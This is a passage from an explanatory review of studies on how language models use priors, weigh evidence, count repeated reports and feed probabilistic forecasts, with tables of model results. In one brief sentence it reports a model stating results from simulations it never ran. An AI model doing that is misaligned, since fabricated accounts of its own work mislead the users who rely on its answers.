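To keep models from recalling the answer to the Linda problem, Suri and colleagues wrote a disguised version. A woman with long hair and a colorful coat sits reading in a café, and the model must say whether she is more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr (2024), in *Meaningless is better*, gave this problem to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2 70B. The models made fewer errors when telling words such as "artist" and "reading" were replaced with codes such as "b321". Models that reasoned step by step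 also did better.

Reading in a café supports "likes to read" far more than it supports "artist", so the error fits the idea that models report support as probability. But the coded versions don't test that idea, because the codes removed every association between the description and the answers. The codes would also have improved the models' answers if the error came from averaging the probabilities of the two parts, or from preferring the answer that matched more of the description. The samples were small, with 20 runs of the original problem per model and 10 of each coded version.

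### Surgeons and irrelevant passages

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, compared models' posteriors with the ones their own answers implied. They tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two models that are now old. They described a man and a woman who work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and asked for the probability that the man was the doctor. GPT-4o typically answered 73% and Claude 67%. The researchers then told the models that the man (or, in other runs, the woman) had performed surgery, and asked for a new probability. They also asked what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery, so that they could calculate the correct posterior from each model's own figures.

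Both models came close to it, as people had in a 2019 experiment with the same questions. But in at least 99% of runs, the models gave exactly 0% as the share of nurses who perform surgery. That makes the likelihood ratio infinite and the posterior 100% whatever the prior, so a model that didn't use its prior at all would have passed. If the models had given 30% for doctors and 1% for nurses, the likelihood ratio would have been 30. A prior of 67% would then lead to a posterior of 98%, and a prior of 33% to one of 94%, so the prior would make at least some difference.

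The experiment measures how well the models use the evidence, and they fell slightly short. Claude's median answer was 95% when it gave its posterior before estimating the percentages, but all 210 answers were 100% when it estimated the percentages first.

The "hypocrisy" in the title is a separate finding. Vitali and Banaji asked the models to rate a person who hears that a man and a woman have both performed surgery and says that the man is more likely to be a doctor. On scales from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness, the median rating was 2 from GPT-4o and 1 from Claude, while people's medians were 3 to 4. Vitali and Banaji see a double standard, because the models had just used sex as a prior themselves in a parallel problem about pilots. A more charitable reading is that the low ratings for accuracy follow from the models' own figures. The models had said in the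 first experiment that no nurse performs surgery, and if so, the man and the woman are both certainly doctors and the person's statement is false.

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Minsu Kim, Sangryul Kim and James Thorne asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o factual questions with and without a passage of evidence. Some passages were correct and helpful, and others were irrelevant, taken from a different question in the same collection. The table gives the models' average stated confidence in their answers, with the share of correct answers in parentheses.

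| Model and questions | No passage | Correct passage | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, science | 85% (67%) | 94% (84%) | 71% (53%) |
| GPT-4o, science | 93% (73%) | 99% (92%) | 86% (70%) |
| GPT-4o, math word problems | 92% (24%) | 99% (97%) | 89% (20%) |

An irrelevant passage should not change the probability of a claim. If a model loses confidence after reading one, that looks like base-rate neglect. In the regression from the section on testing, where c is the weight on the prior, a model with c = 0.5 would keep half of its prior log-odds when the evidence adds nothing. Its confidence would fall from 85% to about 71%, as GPT-3.5's did.

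But accuracy fell too. Confidence was measured for whatever answer the model gave, and an irrelevant passage could make that answer worse, so lower confidence was sometimes appropriate. Confidence also fell less when the passage came from a completely different field, and it didn't fall when the researchers measured it by sampling repeated answers. Distraction therefore explains the result at least as well as neglect of the prior does.

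In the same experiment, stated confidence rose after correct passages and was higher when the evidence was more reliable, for example when it came from a reputable source rather than an anonymous post. Token probabilities did not reflect these differences in reliability. Passages that mixed correct sentences with sentences contradicting them raised confidence almost as much as fully correct ones.

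### Why the prior should count once

To see how models use their priors, Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured those priors before presenting any evidence. They ran more than ten million trials with twelve open models of up to 70 billion parameters. In their main task, a model works out a sum such as 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, after a user or a software tool has reported an answer such as 137. The researchers used the model's token probabilities to measure how likely it found each possible answer, first without the report and then with it.

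Write q(y) for the probability of answer y before the report and p(y) for its probability afterwards. For the reported answer v and the true answer t, the log-odds form of Bayes' rule gives

log [p(v)/p(t)] = log [q(v)/q(t)] + log [P(report | v)/P(report | t)]

The prior appears only in the first term on the right, with a coefficient of 1. The second term, the weight of evidence, does not contain q. Suppose the model finds one wrong answer more plausible than another, so that their prior log-odds against the true answer differ by 3. If reports of the two answers carry equal weight, their posterior log-odds must also differ by 3. Plotting posterior against prior log-odds for many reported answers should therefore give a line with a slope of 1, where the slope is the same c as before.

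Suppose a model finds 137 as plausible as 127 but 138 a hundred times less plausible, and a report of either number multiplies that number's odds by 50.

| Reported answer | Odds relative to 127 before the report | Odds afterwards if c = 1 | Odds afterwards if c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 | 1 to 1 | 50 to 1 | 50 to 1 |
| 138 | 1 to 100 | 1 to 2 | 8 to 1 |

A sound reasoner adopts 137 when that is the report, but keeps 127 when the report is 138. A model with c = 0.4 adopts both wrong answers, because it has lost most of its initial doubt about 138.

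This affects how to read the study's most quotable result, that answers a model already finds probable are more persuasive to it. All nine models in the arithmetic experiments adopted their own most typical wrong answer more often than other wrong answers comparable in size and last digit. Gemma-4-31B adopted its most typical wrong answer 65% of the time, against 6% for the comparable ones. Bayes' rule predicts the same pattern in the model's final answers, so the result is not by itself evidence of the plausibility effect. In the table, 137 comes out ahead of 138 in both columns, and only the slope shows whether the prior had the right influence.

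### Slopes of 0.20 to 0.65

The slope was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models. It was also below 1 in every other domain that Kawada and Kellis measured, including word problems, logic puzzles and physics, where it ranged from 0.13 to 0.69. Slopes below 1 mean that the models underused the prior, which is base-rate neglect. If they had counted the prior twice, once as the prior and again as part of the evidence, the slopes would have been above 1.

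The slopes were much higher when a user reported the answer (0.30 to 0.85) than when a tool reported the same number (0.00 to 0.44). Gemma-4-E4B, a small model, kept 60% of its prior log-odds after a user's report and none after a tool's. Tools are usually more reliable than people at arithmetic, so a tool's report deserves more weight, but that weight belongs in the second term of the equation and shouldn't reduce the multiplier on the prior.

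The benchmark slope of 1 assumes that the source is equally likely to give any of the wrong answers compared. If the source is more likely to make the mistakes that the model finds plausible, a slope below 1 can be correct. Suppose people who get this sum wrong say 137 much more often than 138. A report of 137 is then weaker evidence than a report of 138, because people would often say 137 even if the answer were 127. A model that treats others as prone to its own mistakes should therefore give less weight to reports of plausible wrong answers, which flattens the line. If the chance of the source making each mistake rises with the square root of the model's own probability for that answer, the correct slope is 0.5.

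The difference between users and tools counts against this explanation. A user's mistakes should resemble the model's own more than a calculator's do, so the slope should be lower for users, but it was higher in all nine models. Expected mistakes may still account for part of the shortfall.

These priors, which were the probabilities of an immediate answer without any working, were also unreliable. On 77% to 96% of the eligible problems, depending on the model, the typical wrong answer started out more probable than the right one, often by a factor of hundreds. Someone who knows that their first guesses are this unreliable is right to discount them. The slopes show that the models' final probabilities don't follow from their initial ones by Bayes' rule, but they can't show that a slope of 1 would have made the answers more accurate.

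Sometimes the discount was clearly harmful. Models solved one group of problems 76% of the time unaided, but only 22% of the time when given a report that was wrong but close to the truth. The same kind of report raised their success rate from 0.4% to 16% on problems they could hardly ever solve alone, presumably by putting them near the right number.

The study also measured how much the report itself raised the odds of the reported answer, apart from the prior. The increase in the natural log of the odds was between 7 and 36, which corresponds to likelihood ratios from about 1,100 to 4 million billion. A report from a calculator that is right 99% of the time, and whose errors are spread evenly over 100 numbers, should have a likelihood ratio of 9,900, so the lower increases are reasonable but the higher ones are far too large. The study is unusually informative because it estimates the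 use of the prior and the use of the evidence separately.

Underusing the prior gets worse with each new message if the model treats its current belief as the prior for the next one. After two messages with weights w₁ and w₂, the log-odds are

c² × prior + c × w₁ + w₂

With c = 0.4, only 16% of the original prior remains after two messages and 6% after three. By the time the second message arrives, the first has lost more than half its weight, so the order matters, which it should not for independent evidence. Kawada and Kellis tested this with pairs of messages. As predicted, the later message counted for more, and a second message that agreed with the first added less than the first had. The effect sizes matched the formula only roughly. An exact repeat of the first message had little further effect, which is sensible because it contains no new information.

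### Rejecting an answer and then using it

Models sometimes had good evidence against the reported answer and didn't use it. In one set of logic puzzles, a solution has to satisfy a list of conditions, so finding one is hard but checking one is easy. All twelve models adopted invalid solutions 93% to 100% of the time when a user or tool proposed them. Kawada and Kellis also asked the models to check the same solutions in a separate conversation, with room for working, and eleven of the twelve models rejected at least 90% of them. Qwen3-32B adopted every invalid solution when it had to solve the puzzle, even though it rejected all of them when asked only to check them.

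Part of the explanation may be that the models rarely checked before answering. When they had to judge a whole solution in one word, ten of the twelve could not tell valid solutions from invalid ones at all. In later experiments on physics and molecular biology, models could write up to 4,096 tokens of working before answering, but ten of them typically used no more than 33. Gemma-4-31B wrote more, and it adopted 45% of the wrong answers when its working was relatively short and 21% when it was longest.

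A model can also fail to use information that is available within a single pass through the network. A wrong answer to a sum is easy to reject if its last digit is impossible. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B distinguished answers with the correct last digit from the others 84% of the time, compared with 75% for Gemma-4-E4B. But pushing the activations along the direction that separated these answers changed Gemma's answers and had almost no effect on Llama's, so only Gemma was using the information.

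### Problems that state the numbers

The models in those experiments were fairly small and mostly answered immediately. The strongest models of 2026 can reason at length, and they make few errors when a problem supplies the prior and the likelihoods.

The best recent evidence comes from *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), which tested seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In one problem, the model has to estimate the probability that a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Claims of this kind are true 30% of the time. Three sources have reported on the plant. Each is either careful (right 85% of the time) or careless (right 55% of the time), and the model has to infer which from the source's record. The reports nearly cancel out, so the correct answer is 31%. A model that started from even odds instead of the 30% base rate would get 51%.

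Potash mainly tested whether a model's answers agree with one another. The probability that the plant closes should equal the average of its probability if a certain source is careful and its probability if that source is careless, weighted by how likely each case is. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation and measured the gap between the model's direct answer and this average in natural log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. The average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.37 for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5.

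This agreement doesn't show whether the models used base rates correctly, because the rule holds for any prior. A model that replaced 30% with 50% in every calculation could still follow the rule perfectly. Accuracy is a better test because it depends on the prior and the evidence together, so a small error means that the model used both about correctly. Across all seven models, the average error was 0.09 when the problem stated every number. In the problems about sources, the base rates ranged from 20% to 80%, and ignoring them would by itself have caused an average error of about 0.6. So these models can't have neglected the base rates they were given very much.

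Two other studies support this. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed models a table of past cases and asked for the probability of an outcome in a new one. They also asked for decisions in which one possible mistake was worse than the other. With at most one feature, GPT-5.5 at a medium reasoning setting and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high setting all made perfect decisions. Errors appeared with three to five features, mostly because the stated probabilities were wrong. However, a model can solve these problems by counting the matching cases, without separating a prior from a likelihood.

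The ProteinWorld problems of Filbry and colleagues do supply a separate prior. When recent models had to answer without reasoning, they often picked the right protein but gave it too much or too little probability. The few errors made with reasoning were arithmetic slips. In a harder version, the posterior had no exact formula and required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized this, but without a way to run code, it reported results from simulations it had never run. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the right answer.

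Among models that reason, more reasoning does not always make answers more consistent. The two most consistent models in Potash's study used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used 16,900 and ranked third.

### Problems that leave the prior to the model

Everyday questions rarely include a base rate. A patient who asks what a positive test means seldom says how common the disease is, so the model has to identify that this information is needed and supply a figure.

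Potash's problems go part of the way toward testing this. Some describe the probabilities only in words, saying for example that a careful source is "almost always" correct. The gap between a model's direct answer and its own average grew, especially for claims made up of several linked parts:

| Model | Gap when the problem states the numbers | Gap when it uses words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.01 | 0.16 |
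| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

The average error also rose, from 0.09 to 0.69 across all the problems. But the "correct" answers were based on hidden numbers that the words stood for, and a model that took "usually" to mean 70% when the hidden number was 85% was not making a mistake about probability. The gaps are better evidence of a fault, because a model's answers should be consistent with each other however it interprets the words.

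Claims with several linked parts can also test whether current models still commit the conjunction fallacy. If models still overrated the probability of conjunctions, their direct answers should be higher than the averages calculated from their own figures. Direct answers from Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro tended to be higher on some of these problems, but those from Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to be lower, by 0.32 when the problem used words. Current models therefore don't seem to make this error in general.

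Even the verbal problems describe the base rate in some way. A direct test would give a model an everyday claim and some evidence, let it supply the prior, and check whether the posterior reflects that prior. Nobody seems to have tested the 2026 models this way. Vitali and Banaji used models' own priors but ended up with infinite likelihood ratios. Kawada and Kellis also used them and got a clear result, but they tested quick answers from open models to problems with a definite solution. There is little reason to assume that GPT-6.1 Sol neglects base rates because Llama-3.1-8B does, or that it looks for a base rate when the problem doesn't mention one.

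### Do larger models and training help?

Imran and colleagues tested whether larger models update more as Bayes' rule requires. They measured the correlation between how far a model's log-odds moved after the evidence and how far they should have moved given the model's own likelihoods. The correlation rose from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model, with 0.14 billion parameters, to 0.74 for Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion. Across all the models they tested, it was closely related to the logarithm of the number of parameters.

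The correlation can be high even when the updates are far too small, because halving every update leaves it unchanged. Size helped less with the slope, which rose from 0.38 to 0.46 between Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and from 0.39 to 0.48 between Qwen models with 3 and 14 billion.

The slope measures the use of the evidence. The correlation mixes in the use of the prior, in a way that is hard to undo. With weights b on the evidence and c on the prior, as in the earlier regression, the update that Imran and colleagues measured is

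update = b × weight of evidence + (c − 1) × prior log-odds

When c is below 1, the last term acts like noise and lowers the correlation. If b is 0.4, c is 0.6, and the prior and the evidence vary equally and independently, the slope is 0.4 and the correlation is 0.71, close to what the larger models showed. A model with b = 0.4 that doesn't neglect the prior but makes some random errors could produce the same slope and correlation. The improvement with size might therefore reflect better use of the prior, or just less random error.

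Kawada and Kellis measured the weight on the prior and found no simple relation to model size. For reports from users, the weight was 0.30 in Qwen3-4B, 0.45 in the 14-billion-parameter version and 0.44 in the 32-billion-parameter version. Two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, which differ mainly in their later training, had weights of 0.65 and 0.85.

Another option is training aimed at the problem, such as "Bayesian teaching" (Qiu and colleagues, 2026), in which a model learns to imitate the predictions of a program that follows Bayes' rule. Sun and colleagues describe it as an attempt to improve how models update their beliefs in conversations with users. A model could make better predictions in these conversations by using the prior better, the evidence better, or both, so overall accuracy can't show which it has learned.

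Sun and colleagues trained models by rewarding either accurate probabilities or good decisions. Rewarding accurate probabilities improved the probabilities that models stated, but did not necessarily improve their decisions. Rewarding good decisions improved decisions without making the stated probabilities more accurate. Training on both improved both, but the gains depended on asking questions in the same format as during training. A model could therefore learn to put the probability of the rare disease at 1.8% after a positive test and still recommend treatment as if it were 95%.

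## Do models keep track of how much evidence stands behind a probability?

Suppose one coin has landed heads once in two tosses, and another has landed heads 20 times in 40. If every possible bias was equally likely to begin with, the probability of heads on the next toss, after k heads in n tosses, is

p = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

This gives 2/4 for the first coin and 21/42 for the second, so both have a 50% chance of heads. But if the next toss lands heads, the probability rises to 60% for the first coin and only 51% for the second. If the next five tosses all land heads, the probabilities rise to 78% and 55%.

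The two coins differ in the amount of evidence behind the probability, which is distinct from both the posterior probability and support. The posterior probability of heads is 50% for both coins. It was also 50% before anyone tossed either coin, so neither set of tosses supports or undermines the claim "the next toss will land heads" on any of the usual measures.

The 40 tosses do support another claim, that the coin is roughly fair. The probability that its chance of heads lies between 40% and 60% is 20% before any tosses, 30% after one head in two tosses and 81% after 20 heads in 40. Someone who hears only "50%" doesn't learn how likely the coin is to be roughly fair. Griffin and Tversky found that people tend to neglect the amount of evidence. A model's first answer can't show whether it does the same, so one has to supply more evidence and see how far the answer moves.

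### From movement to a number of observations

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, did this with coin tosses. They used six routes to give a model a belief about a coin:

- a record that lists every toss in order
- a summary that gives only the numbers of heads and tails
- a probability reported by a source with a stated track record
- an instruction to assume a certain probability
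- a steering vector, which is a change to the model's activations that pushes its answer toward heads or tails
- activations copied from the end of a long record into a short one.

They then added new tosses, usually 16, of which either 25% or 75% were heads, and asked again. To measure how much the old and new evidence each counted, they fitted

new estimate = constant + A × old share of heads + S × new share of heads

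For someone who follows Bayes' rule, with n old tosses and m new ones, A is n/(n + m + 2) and S is m/(n + m + 2). Dividing one by the other gives A/S = n/m, and therefore

n = m × A/S

For a model, the right-hand side is the number of tosses that its old belief effectively counts as. With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, the correct slopes are 0.78 and 0.20, and the formula gives 64. A model with slopes of 0.55 and 0.35 treats the 64 tosses like about 25. As in the earlier regression, hedging every answer toward 50% doesn't change the ratio of the slopes. Li and colleagues call this number the "weight" of a belief, but it is an amount of evidence.

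They also worded the question in two ways, asking either for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or for the probability, as a percentage, that the next toss lands heads. The correct number is the same for both.

### Sixty-four tosses, listed or counted

A list of 64 tosses and the statement that 27 of 64 tosses were heads are the same evidence about a coin, so both should be worth 64. Li and colleagues tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, without letting them reason first. The record was worth between 20 and 53 tosses, depending on the model and the question, and the summary between 9 and 151. These are the results for six of the models:

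| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Larger models did no better overall. The three largest treated records and summaries almost alike when asked about the next toss, but gave both at most half their proper value. The errors went in both directions, so no fixed correction would remove them. Qwen3-32B, for example, gave the summary five times the value of the record under one question and slightly less than the record under the other.

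In the clearest demonstration, which doesn't rely on regression, Li and colleagues picked out records and summaries of 64 tosses that had led a model to nearly the same estimate, within two percentage points. They then added the same 16 tosses to each, either mostly heads or mostly tails. The estimate should end up about 10 points higher after mostly heads than after mostly tails. For Gemma-3-27B, the gap was 15 points with a record and 24 with a summary. For Qwen3.8-27B, it was 11 points with a record and 4 with a summary. Of the six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, only Qwen3-32B had the same gap in both cases. The three largest models also had nearly equal gaps, but of 16 to 19 points instead of 10.

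A correct probability doesn't show that a model has kept track of the evidence behind it. Calibration tests that score only one answer per question can't detect a failure to do so, because the failure appears only when the model is given more evidence.

Even the layout of the text affects how strongly Qwen3-8B responds to new evidence. When 16 new tosses followed a record of 64, its next-token probability of heads should have responded to the new tosses with a slope of 0.20. The slope was 0.71 when the new tosses were on their own line and 0.08 when they continued the record's line.

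How much evidence testimony provides depends on how far one trusts the source, so there is no single correct amount. But a model should at least treat the same testimony as the same amount of evidence, whatever the question. When a source reported a probability, Qwen3-8B treated the report as equivalent to 288 tosses when asked about the next 100 tosses, and to 10 when asked about the next toss.

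### Where a model holds its evidence

Li and colleagues propose that these models keep no running count of the evidence and instead make a new estimate from the text they are given each time they answer. The form of the text and the wording of the question would then determine how much evidence a model recovers.

The steering experiments fit this idea in two of the three models where the researchers could test it. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, a one-time change to the activations shifted the answer about as much as a real change in the record did. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of that shift remained in Llama-3.1-8B and 24% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 42% and 43% of the difference between real records. The new evidence removed the shift, since a passage of the same length about a town library left it in place. The steered belief had no text behind it for the model to reread. But in Qwen3.8-27B,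 the shift lasted at least as well as a belief formed from a real record. This may be because most of that model's layers pass a running state forward instead of looking back at earlier text, but the researchers steered only one model of this kind.

They also tried to change the amount of evidence the model registered separately from its answer. In Qwen3.8-27B, they copied the activations at the end of a 64-toss record into an 8-toss record. The short record was still worth only about 2 tosses by their measure, while the long one was worth 21. In Llama-3.1-8B, they hid the first 48 tosses of a 64-toss record from everything that came after the record. The model had processed the last 16 tosses with the first 48 in view, so the activations for those 16 could have carried the full count forward. But the record lost 71% of its value. Its influence on the current answer also fell by 66%, so the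 experiment can't show whether the model stores the amount of evidence separately from the answer. None of these tests traces the mechanism inside the network.

The answers models give after reasoning are better evidence for the proposal. Li and colleagues let three of the Qwen models reason before answering the question about the next toss. These models gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67, whether they saw a record or a summary, compared with 16 to 107 without reasoning. In nearly all the written reasoning, the models added the old and new counts after the new tosses arrived and calculated the answer from the total.

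Once the models had written down a count, they based their answers on it rather than on the tosses, even when the count was wrong. Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads in a record that had 27 and answered 41% instead of 42%. Qwen3.8-27B made 183 miscounts that should have changed its answer, and its answer matched the miscount in 179 of those cases.

Some commercial models came close to the right value. Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning cannot be switched off, valued both the record and the summary at 66 tosses. Gemini 4 Argon, with reasoning off, valued them at 58 to 64. GPT-6 Sol, also with reasoning off, valued the record at 67 to 72 tosses but the summary at only 39 to 49.

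Writing out the count works for coins because tosses can be counted. The evidence that exercise improves sleep comes from trials that differ in size and quality, so nobody can say how many coin tosses it is worth. A probability reported by a source also comes without a count. When the models reasoned about one, they used different rules and treated the report as worth anywhere from 3 to 9 tosses.

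### Counting one source several times

Weighing real evidence also requires deciding which observations are independent. Adding up the weights of reports that share a source counts the same evidence more than once. This can raise a posterior too far even if the model uses the prior correctly and isn't influenced by how plausible the claim is.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built problems in which the correct discount for reports that share a source is known exactly. A hidden state is either 0 or 1, and two sources issue three reports each. Every report is right 65% of the time. Each source forms its own reading of the state, and its reports repeat that reading, sometimes with a copying error. A source's three reports are independent if all the errors come from copying, and identical if they all come from the reading.

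Suppose the reading is right 74.9% of the time and each report has a 19.9% chance of a slip. The probability that all three reports say "1" is then

- 0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ = 0.387 if the state is 1
- 0.251 × 0.801³ + 0.749 × 0.199³ = 0.135 if the state is 0.

The three related reports have a likelihood ratio of about 2.9, compared with 1.86 (0.65/0.35) for a single report and 6.4 for three independent ones. On the logarithmic scale, they are equivalent to 1.70 independent reports. The table gives the exact values for three agreeing reports from one source at the study's four levels of dependence.

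| Correlation between the reports' errors | Likelihood ratio | Equivalent number of independent reports | Posterior from a prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 1 | 65% |

The prompts stated all the numbers needed for this calculation. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both at a low reasoning setting, came within 0.1 percentage points of the exact posterior in all but one or two of 2,976 problems. Other models did much worse. When the three reports were perfect copies and should have counted as one, Claude Haiku 5.5 counted them as 2.9 reports, Qwen2.5-32B as 3.4 and Gemma-3-27B as 5.5. With Gemma's weighting, three copies of one report would raise a probability of 50% to 97% instead of 65%.

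Only part of Haiku's excess came from double counting. Haiku also overreacted to evidence in general, giving three independent reports the weight of 3.9. It did discount copies, but only by a quarter when the correct discount was two-thirds. GPT-6 Luna underreacted, and about half of its answers repeated the prior.

A model can answer many of these problems correctly without tracking the dependence between reports. If one source says "1" three times and the other says "0" three times, the evidence cancels and the posterior equals the prior, whether the model counts each source as one report or as three.

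Telling the model to use only the earliest report from each source is a good remedy only when the later reports add nothing new. With perfect copies, this instruction reduced Haiku's average squared error from 0.031 to 0.001. But when the reports were independent, it raised Haiku's error from 0.014 to 0.043, and it raised the errors of Opus and Sol from almost nothing to 0.044 because they followed it exactly and ignored good evidence.

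### Reprints and repeated trials

News outlets rarely state how much their reports depend on one another. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that at least 19% of 200,000 sampled news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. They then gave four models false claims about invented people, supported by either one report or three identical reprints from different outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims when given one report and 71% when given three reprints. The share accepted by phi4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, rose from 21% to 90%.

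The people were invented, so the models had no way to tell that the claims were false, and accepting one wasn't necessarily a mistake. The increase in acceptance is harder to defend. A reprint may be slight evidence that another editor found the story credible, but the effect barely changed when a note said that all the reports came from one wire story. The models also weren't simply adding up reports, since both accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three.

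Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the claims after one report, 76% after three copies and none after three copies with the note. The drop to none looks like an overcorrection, because three copies of one story should count about as much as one report. The forced choice between true and false seems to explain much of the overcorrection. When the model could also answer "unsure", it gave that answer for 89% of the claims with one report and for all of them with the note.

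Medical reviewers have the same problem when several papers describe one clinical trial. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether models recognize that the papers share a trial and, separately, whether they allow for this when they combine the evidence. They found that models can recognize the shared trial without allowing for it.

### The same words in one record or four

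Search software often splits a long document into pieces before passing them to a model, and this too can change how much the document counts. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small open models passages for and against an answer to a yes-or-no question. They presented the 160 words on one side as either one record or four, keeping the words and their order the same.

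Splitting text from one document into four records raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points, and merging text from four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. These questions have no exact posterior, so Liu and colleagues used a simpler standard, under which each source should make one limited contribution, however many records it fills. By that standard, neither change should have affected the probability.

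The models' errors are partly due to the input. A reader has some reason to think that four numbered records come from four sources and that a single record comes from one. A model that used the layout as information about the sources would be making a reasonable inference from misleading input.

That doesn't explain the whole effect, however. In a further test, both versions had six numbered slots and differed only in how many slots the words filled. Spreading the words over four slots still raised the probability in all 16 comparisons, though by less, between 0.6 and 13 points.

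The effect of using separate slots was also inconsistent. Liu and colleagues wrote four differently worded texts from the same advertising brief for an invented product. Putting each text in its own slot, instead of all four in one, made them 10 to 27 points more persuasive for three of the models but 4 points less persuasive for Mistral-7B. When the texts came from four independent sources, using four slots instead of one raised Qwen3-8B's probability by 41 points with the records in one order and lowered it by 50 points with the order reversed. Both orders had the same number of sources and records.

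## What does the confusion do to AI forecasts?

Most forecasting systems built on language models first gather news and data about a question, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates in March, and then turn what they have found into a probability. Many systems leave the second step entirely to the model. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), for example, the model reads the evidence it has collected and states how probable the event is.

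Other systems take a prior from historical data, a prediction market or the model's background knowledge. They then ask the model, separately for each news item, how many times more likely the report would be if the bank were going to cut rates than if it weren't. Ordinary code multiplies the prior odds by these likelihood ratios. With a prior of 20% and two independent reports whose ratios are 3 and 2, the odds go from 1:4 to 6:4, and the forecast is 60%.

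Combining a prior with a model's assessment of the evidence only works if the model reports just how strongly the evidence supports the claim. If it reports the posterior probability instead, the calculation counts the prior twice.

### Counting the prior twice

Suppose the prior is 80% and a news item has a true likelihood ratio of 1.5. The odds should rise from 4 to 6, which makes the forecast 86%. If the model is prompted for the likelihood ratio but returns the posterior odds of 6, the code multiplies 4 by 6 and the forecast becomes 96%.

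With a low prior, the confusion can move the forecast in the wrong direction. If the prior is 10% and the likelihood ratio is 3, the odds should rise from 1/9 to 1/3, a forecast of 25%. A model that returns 1/3 as the ratio lowers the odds to 1/27, which cuts the forecast from 10% to 3.6% even though the news favored the event.

| Prior | True likelihood ratio | Correct forecast | Forecast if posterior odds replace the ratio |
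|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.5 | 86% | 96% |
| 80% | 0.5 | 67% | 89% |
| 50% | 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 3 | 25% | 3.6% |

In log-odds, the mistaken forecast is twice the prior plus the weight of evidence. Supporting evidence therefore lowers the forecast below the prior whenever the correct posterior is below 50%, and opposing evidence raises it above the prior whenever the correct posterior is above 50%. The mistake has no effect when the prior is 50%, so a developer who tests the system only on questions with that prior won't detect it.

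Even a partial substitution can make a system more certain of its initial view as it reads more. Suppose the system adds 30% of the prior log-odds to the log of each likelihood ratio, and it reads five articles that have no bearing on the question. With a prior of 80%, it gives each article a ratio of about 1.5 instead of 1, and together the articles raise the forecast to 97%. With a prior of 10%, the same five articles lower it to 0.4%.

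News about the future often contains other people's forecasts, and a system can easily mistake their odds for the strength of new evidence. Suppose its prior for a rate cut is 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and an article reports that bookmakers put the chance at 86%, or about 6 to 1. The bookmakers' odds are a posterior, presumably based on most of the same information as the system's prior. Multiplying 4 by 6 counts that information twice and gives 96%, when the answer should be somewhere near 86%.

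### Asking how typical the news is

In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Kevin Murphy, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, compared several ways of getting likelihoods from a model. The simplest was to ask for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in one question. The answers were inflated and often had the wrong sign, and the forecasts based on them were worse than those from every other method.

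The method that did better never mentions a ratio. The system tells the model to assume that the event will happen and to rate from 0 to 10 how typical the new evidence would be of such a world. In a separate call, the model assumes that the event won't happen and rates the same evidence again. The weight of evidence is then

log [(rating if yes + 0.5) / (rating if no + 0.5)]

Ratings of 8 and 5 give a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Adding 0.5 to each rating prevents a rating of zero from producing an infinite weight, and keeps any single search result from multiplying or dividing the odds by more than 21.

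The wrong signs and inflated values could be explained by a model returning posterior odds, which would have the wrong sign when evidence supports an improbable event and be too large when it supports a probable one. Murphy did not test that explanation. The stated reasons for preferring typicality ratings are that they come more naturally to a language model than probabilities do, and that separate calls stop the model from dividing its answer between the two outcomes as if it were choosing one. A model might also get signs wrong because it puts the wrong outcome on top of the fraction or is bad at logarithms. Sorting the wrong-signed answers by prior would help distinguish these explanations. If the model is reporting the posterior, its sign errors on supporting evidence should be concentrated among events with a posterior below 50%.

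Even with typicality ratings, Murphy had to shrink the weights before adding them to the prior. This is called tempering, and the formula is

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + α × sum of the weights

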